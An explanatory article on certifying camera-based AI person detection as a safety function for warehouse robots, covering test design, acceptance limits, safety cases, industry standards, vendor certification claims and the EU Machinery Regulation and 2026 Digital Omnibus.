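The number of tests needed depends on the risk reduction that the hazard analysis requires. If the model detects the person in all 3,000 of 3,000 independent encounters with crouching people, the developers can say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than one in 1,000.

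To get stable results, developers must keep training and test data strictly separate. If they shuffle 100,000 video frames and reserve a tenth for testing, they will test the model on the same people, vests and aisles that appeared in training. They should instead reserve every frame from certain people, days and aisles, and ISO/IEC suggests that a separate team could do the testing. The testers can then mirror, dim or slightly blur each image and check that the model still detects the person. This is called metamorphic testing, and it needs no new labels because the correct answer stays the same. ISO/IEC also advises developers to prefer a smaller model if it meets the other objectives, because large models can be too sensitive to changes in the input.

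All these tests depend on the developers knowing the right answers. Suppose the people who label 100,000 images overlook a person in 50 of them. If the model misses the same 50 people, the test does not count those errors. Comparing the model's answers with another system's can expose such errors, but ISO/IEC warns that this is likely to fail if both systems learned from the same data.

### Acceptance limits

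The developers should set their limits before they see any results, or they may be tempted to fit the limits to the model. For the robot, they might require:

- no miss in 3,000 staged encounters for each situation in the hazard table
- no miss in 500,000 hours of normal warehouse operation, which supports the limit of six per million hours
- no more than one false stop per robot per shift.

They need both the staged encounters and the long test. Suppose someone stands on a ladder in one of every ten million encounters. The 500,000 hours contain five million encounters, probably none of them with a ladder. A model that misses everyone on a ladder could therefore pass the long test, and it would stay within the limit of six misses in ten million. The staged encounters would reveal this failure, but only the long test measures how often the model fails in ordinary traffic.

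The limit on false stops reduces the temptation to make the detector less sensitive.

A fleet of 100 robots would collect the 500,000 hours in about seven months. During that time, the laser scanner still stops the robots, and the computer only records when the camera would have stopped them. Reviewers examine every case where the scanner detected an obstacle and the camera missed it. The test robots need another sensor to cover the gap above the scanner's beam.

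The developers also have to test the complete robot. As ISO/IEC explains, physical tests show some effects that are hard to simulate, such as hardware delays. Testers should cover the lens, unplug the camera and freeze its picture. A frozen picture of an empty aisle is the most dangerous of these faults, because the model will correctly find nobody in it while the robot drives towards someone.

### The safety case and the time after release

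In the safety case, the developers claim that the stopping function meets SIL 1 in this building at speeds up to 0.3 m/s, and they link each part of the claim to evidence. The assessor should be able to trace each hazard to its images, acceptance limit and test results, including results from earlier versions that failed. Some parts of the claim rest on judgement. For example, the developers have to explain why six types of clothing are enough and why the staged falls resemble real ones.

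ISO/IEC recommends collecting data in operation to check whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. Suppose the owner removes the scanners from 90 robots and keeps them on the other ten as a check. Together, those ten robots run 7,300 hours a month. If the model were exactly at its limit, the chance of finding a miss among them in any one month would be only about 4%, so a single miss is a good reason to refit the scanners to the other 90 and investigate.

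Every retrained model has to pass the staged encounters and the seven-month test again, so the owner can't count on a new model to solve an urgent problem. If new hooded coats cause the model to miss people in November, a replacement would not be ready until June. Changing the coats or keeping people out of the robots' aisles would be quicker.

### Methods from cars, universities and aviation

Engineers in other fields have documented more of this route. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), supplements the car standard ISO 26262. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a free method from the University of York. The aviation document has two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324, because SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe are writing it together.

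| Document | Main contribution | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements for the whole AI life cycle, from safety management to operation | Published in December 2024 |
| AMLAS | Six stages with templates for the safety case | Available since 2021 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Development process for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems | Draft |

AMLAS is the closest match to the camera's route. Its stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and developers write part of the safety case at each stage. They need the results of a hazard analysis before they start, because AMLAS begins with the safety requirements the system places on the model. AMLAS sets no error rate for a SIL, so the robot's developers would still have to justify their six misses in ten million.

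The ISO car specification goes further on data and operation. It defines a separate life cycle for datasets, with safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. A clause on operation covers periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument and the steps after retraining, including new validation and approval. The specification also contains requirements for conformity, which TR 5469 lacks. The robot's developers could use these methods, but conformity with a car specification would not show that the robot meets IEC 61508.

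The aviation draft covers models that developers train and then freeze before release. It adds a process for the machine learning part alongside the existing standards for conventional software and hardware. After publication, the aviation authorities would still have to accept the process.

### Products that claim to be safe

Little public evidence exists of independently certified AI safety functions, and much of it comes from sellers. The table draws on Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), product pages from NVIDIA and LUIS Technology, and trade reports in Rocking Robots and All About Industries. PL d, a grade from the machinery standard ISO 13849, roughly corresponds to SIL 2.

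| Product | Job | Certified part and grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invanta's AI camera sensor | Stops a machine when someone enters a critical zone | The sensor, SIL 1 | Vendor's claim |
| NVIDIA's IGX Orin computer with a camera | Warns workers near mobile machines or stops the machines | A microcontroller in the computer | Vendor's claim |
| LUIS's AI camera | Warns a driver about people near the vehicle | None named; LUIS uses the term "safety ready" | Vendor's claim |
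| MR-1 industrial robot | Detects nearby people and objects and adjusts its movement | 47 safety functions, PL d | Maker's claim in the trade press |
| ADAR ultrasonic sensor | Detects obstacles around a robot in three dimensions | The sensor, SIL 2 and PL d | Trade report of a certificate from exida |

Invanta's sensor is the most similar to the robot's camera. In April 2025 the company announced that the sensor was the first of its kind with such a certificate. The certificate is an important precedent if it covers the model's missed detections, but a much weaker one if it covers only the electronics and the checks around the model. A buyer should therefore ask for the certificate and its report, and check them for the permitted lighting, distances and clothing, the model version, and the evidence for the failure rate.

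The other claims show how easily a buyer can mistake the certified part for the AI. NVIDIA's safety-certified microcontroller may switch off a machine dependably, but it can't do so if the camera's model has missed the worker. LUIS's safety controller monitors the video pipeline and the functioning of the AI. However, LUIS Technology's *The world's first safe AI camera* describes a camera that warns the driver, who still has to brake. The MR-1's maker presents its certificate as a foundation for AI-powered robots, but a certificate for the functions that keep people safe from such a robot does not cover the quality of the AI that directs it.

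The table includes ADAR for contrast, because it measures reflected sound and does not need to recognise a person in a picture. Its makers give a probability of dangerous failure below 1.5 in ten million per hour, or 15% of what SIL 2 allows, which leaves most of the allowance for the computer and brakes. So an owner who mainly wants to cover the space above the laser scanner's beam may not need AI.

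Two other projects were at an earlier stage when their organisers described them. exida (2023) announced a pilot project in which the vehicle perception company Provizio aimed to certify machine-learning radar products under ISO 26262 and IEC 61508. The announcement marks the start of an assessment and is not a certificate. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype camera system that detects people working near robots.

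### When EU law requires an independent assessment

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), will change who has to check such products when it starts to apply on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers may still check most machinery and declare its conformity themselves, but for the six categories in Part A of Annex I they always need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

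Two of the six categories concern AI. One is safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The other is machinery with such systems built in, though the independent assessment then covers only those systems. The manufacturer can have the notified body examine a sample of the design, assess the company's full quality system, or verify each unit. One concern in the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021) is whether manufacturers can fully assess the risks of machine learning before they sell a product.

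The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and the robot's camera is a borderline case because its developers freeze the model before release. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the vast majority of AI systems in use have fixed parameters. But it argues that the term refers to a system's capability and so covers some models that no longer learn after release. Intertek sells assessments and would benefit from this broad reading.

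There is also a case for a narrow reading that excludes frozen models. Annex III, which contains the safety requirements, requires manufacturers to assess hazards that could arise from an "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour after they put the machine on the market, and a frozen model doesn't evolve in that sense. But this reading would leave most of the AI in use outside Part A, even though a trained model is about as hard to assess whether or not it keeps learning.

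For the robot's camera, the consequences depend on who sells it. If a supplier sells it separately, it is a protective device that detects people, which belongs to Part B of Annex I. The supplier may assess such a device without a notified body only by following harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the relevant requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, reports that harmonised standards for AI under the regulation are not yet available. The supplier would therefore probably need a notified body on either reading.

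A manufacturer that builds the same camera into its own robot may be able to avoid an independent check. The regulation defines safety components as products sold separately, and Annex I does not list warehouse robots. On the narrow reading, the manufacturer could therefore do its own assessment of the whole robot. It makes little sense for safety that the same model might get an independent check when the camera is sold separately but not when it is built into the manufacturer's own robot.

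Annex III also requires that a self-evolving control system not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and that people be able to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for one year. A log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale must remain available for five years.

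Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and a camera model that may miss six people in ten million cannot literally meet that requirement. But European Union lawmakers accept that the state of the art may not allow manufacturers to meet every objective, and in that case require them to come as close as possible. The developers must therefore still show in the safety case that six misses in ten million are few enough.

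### The 2026 Digital Omnibus

Until July 2026, AI safety components in machinery were also due to come under the high-risk rules of the EU AI Act. On 27 July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Most of the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B. The corresponding requirements belong in the law for the product.

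The Commission has to add those requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts itself unless Parliament or the member states' governments object. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can follow harmonised standards written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that their products meet the matching requirements.

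A robot sold in 2027 will therefore have to meet the Machinery Regulation but not yet the additional AI requirements. Its developers would still be wise to record the origin of their training data from the start, because they may be unable to reconstruct it in 2028.

The Omnibus also changes the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which affects who will have to meet the new requirements. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Functions intended only to assist users or optimise performance do not count. The robot's stopping function therefore qualifies, but software that only plans faster routes does not.

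A camera that warns a forklift driver is harder to classify, because its seller could describe it as user assistance. The definition still includes components whose failure endangers people, so this description might not exempt the camera. The unclear term "self-evolving" also affects whether the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply, because the Act treats AI in a product as high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment. A manufacturer who can assess its own robot may therefore also avoid those requirements.

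### Trade unions and machine builders

In an article in Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects to the move. It fears that the Commission will dilute the AI Act's safeguards when it transfers them, and that workers will have to wait until 2028 for protection. In its example, a forklift's AI fails to detect a colleague behind some boxes, and the driver has to brake at the last moment. Nobody can find out whether the sensors, the training data or the model caused the failure. ETUC wants a clear timetable, and it wants unions and safety experts to be involved. It also points out that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work.

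Parts of the machinery industry lobbied persistently for simpler compliance, according to ETUC, and a Northern Ireland Assembly document describes the Omnibus as well received by industry. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments of the AI component under the AI Act and of the complete machine. A single assessment also makes sense for safety, because a SIL applies to the whole stopping function and somebody has to judge the camera, computer and brakes together. But a single assessment does not require weaker rules for the AI, and European Union lawmakers confirm in the Omnibus that manufacturers could already combine much of the work under the AI Act.

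ETUC's concern about the content of the new rules is better founded than its concern about the delay. The high-risk requirements had not yet begun to apply to machinery, and the Omnibus postpones them to the same date, 2 August 2028, for products that remain in Section A. Workers have therefore lost no protection that was already in force, but they have lost certainty about the requirements, which the Commission still has to put into the Machinery Regulation.

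ETUC also overstates its case when it writes that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. If the forklift's system counts as self-evolving, the manufacturer needs an independent assessment and must enable the recording of safety-related decisions. But the records are only for demonstrating conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. That provision would not give the driver or the safety representative in ETUC's example a right to see them.
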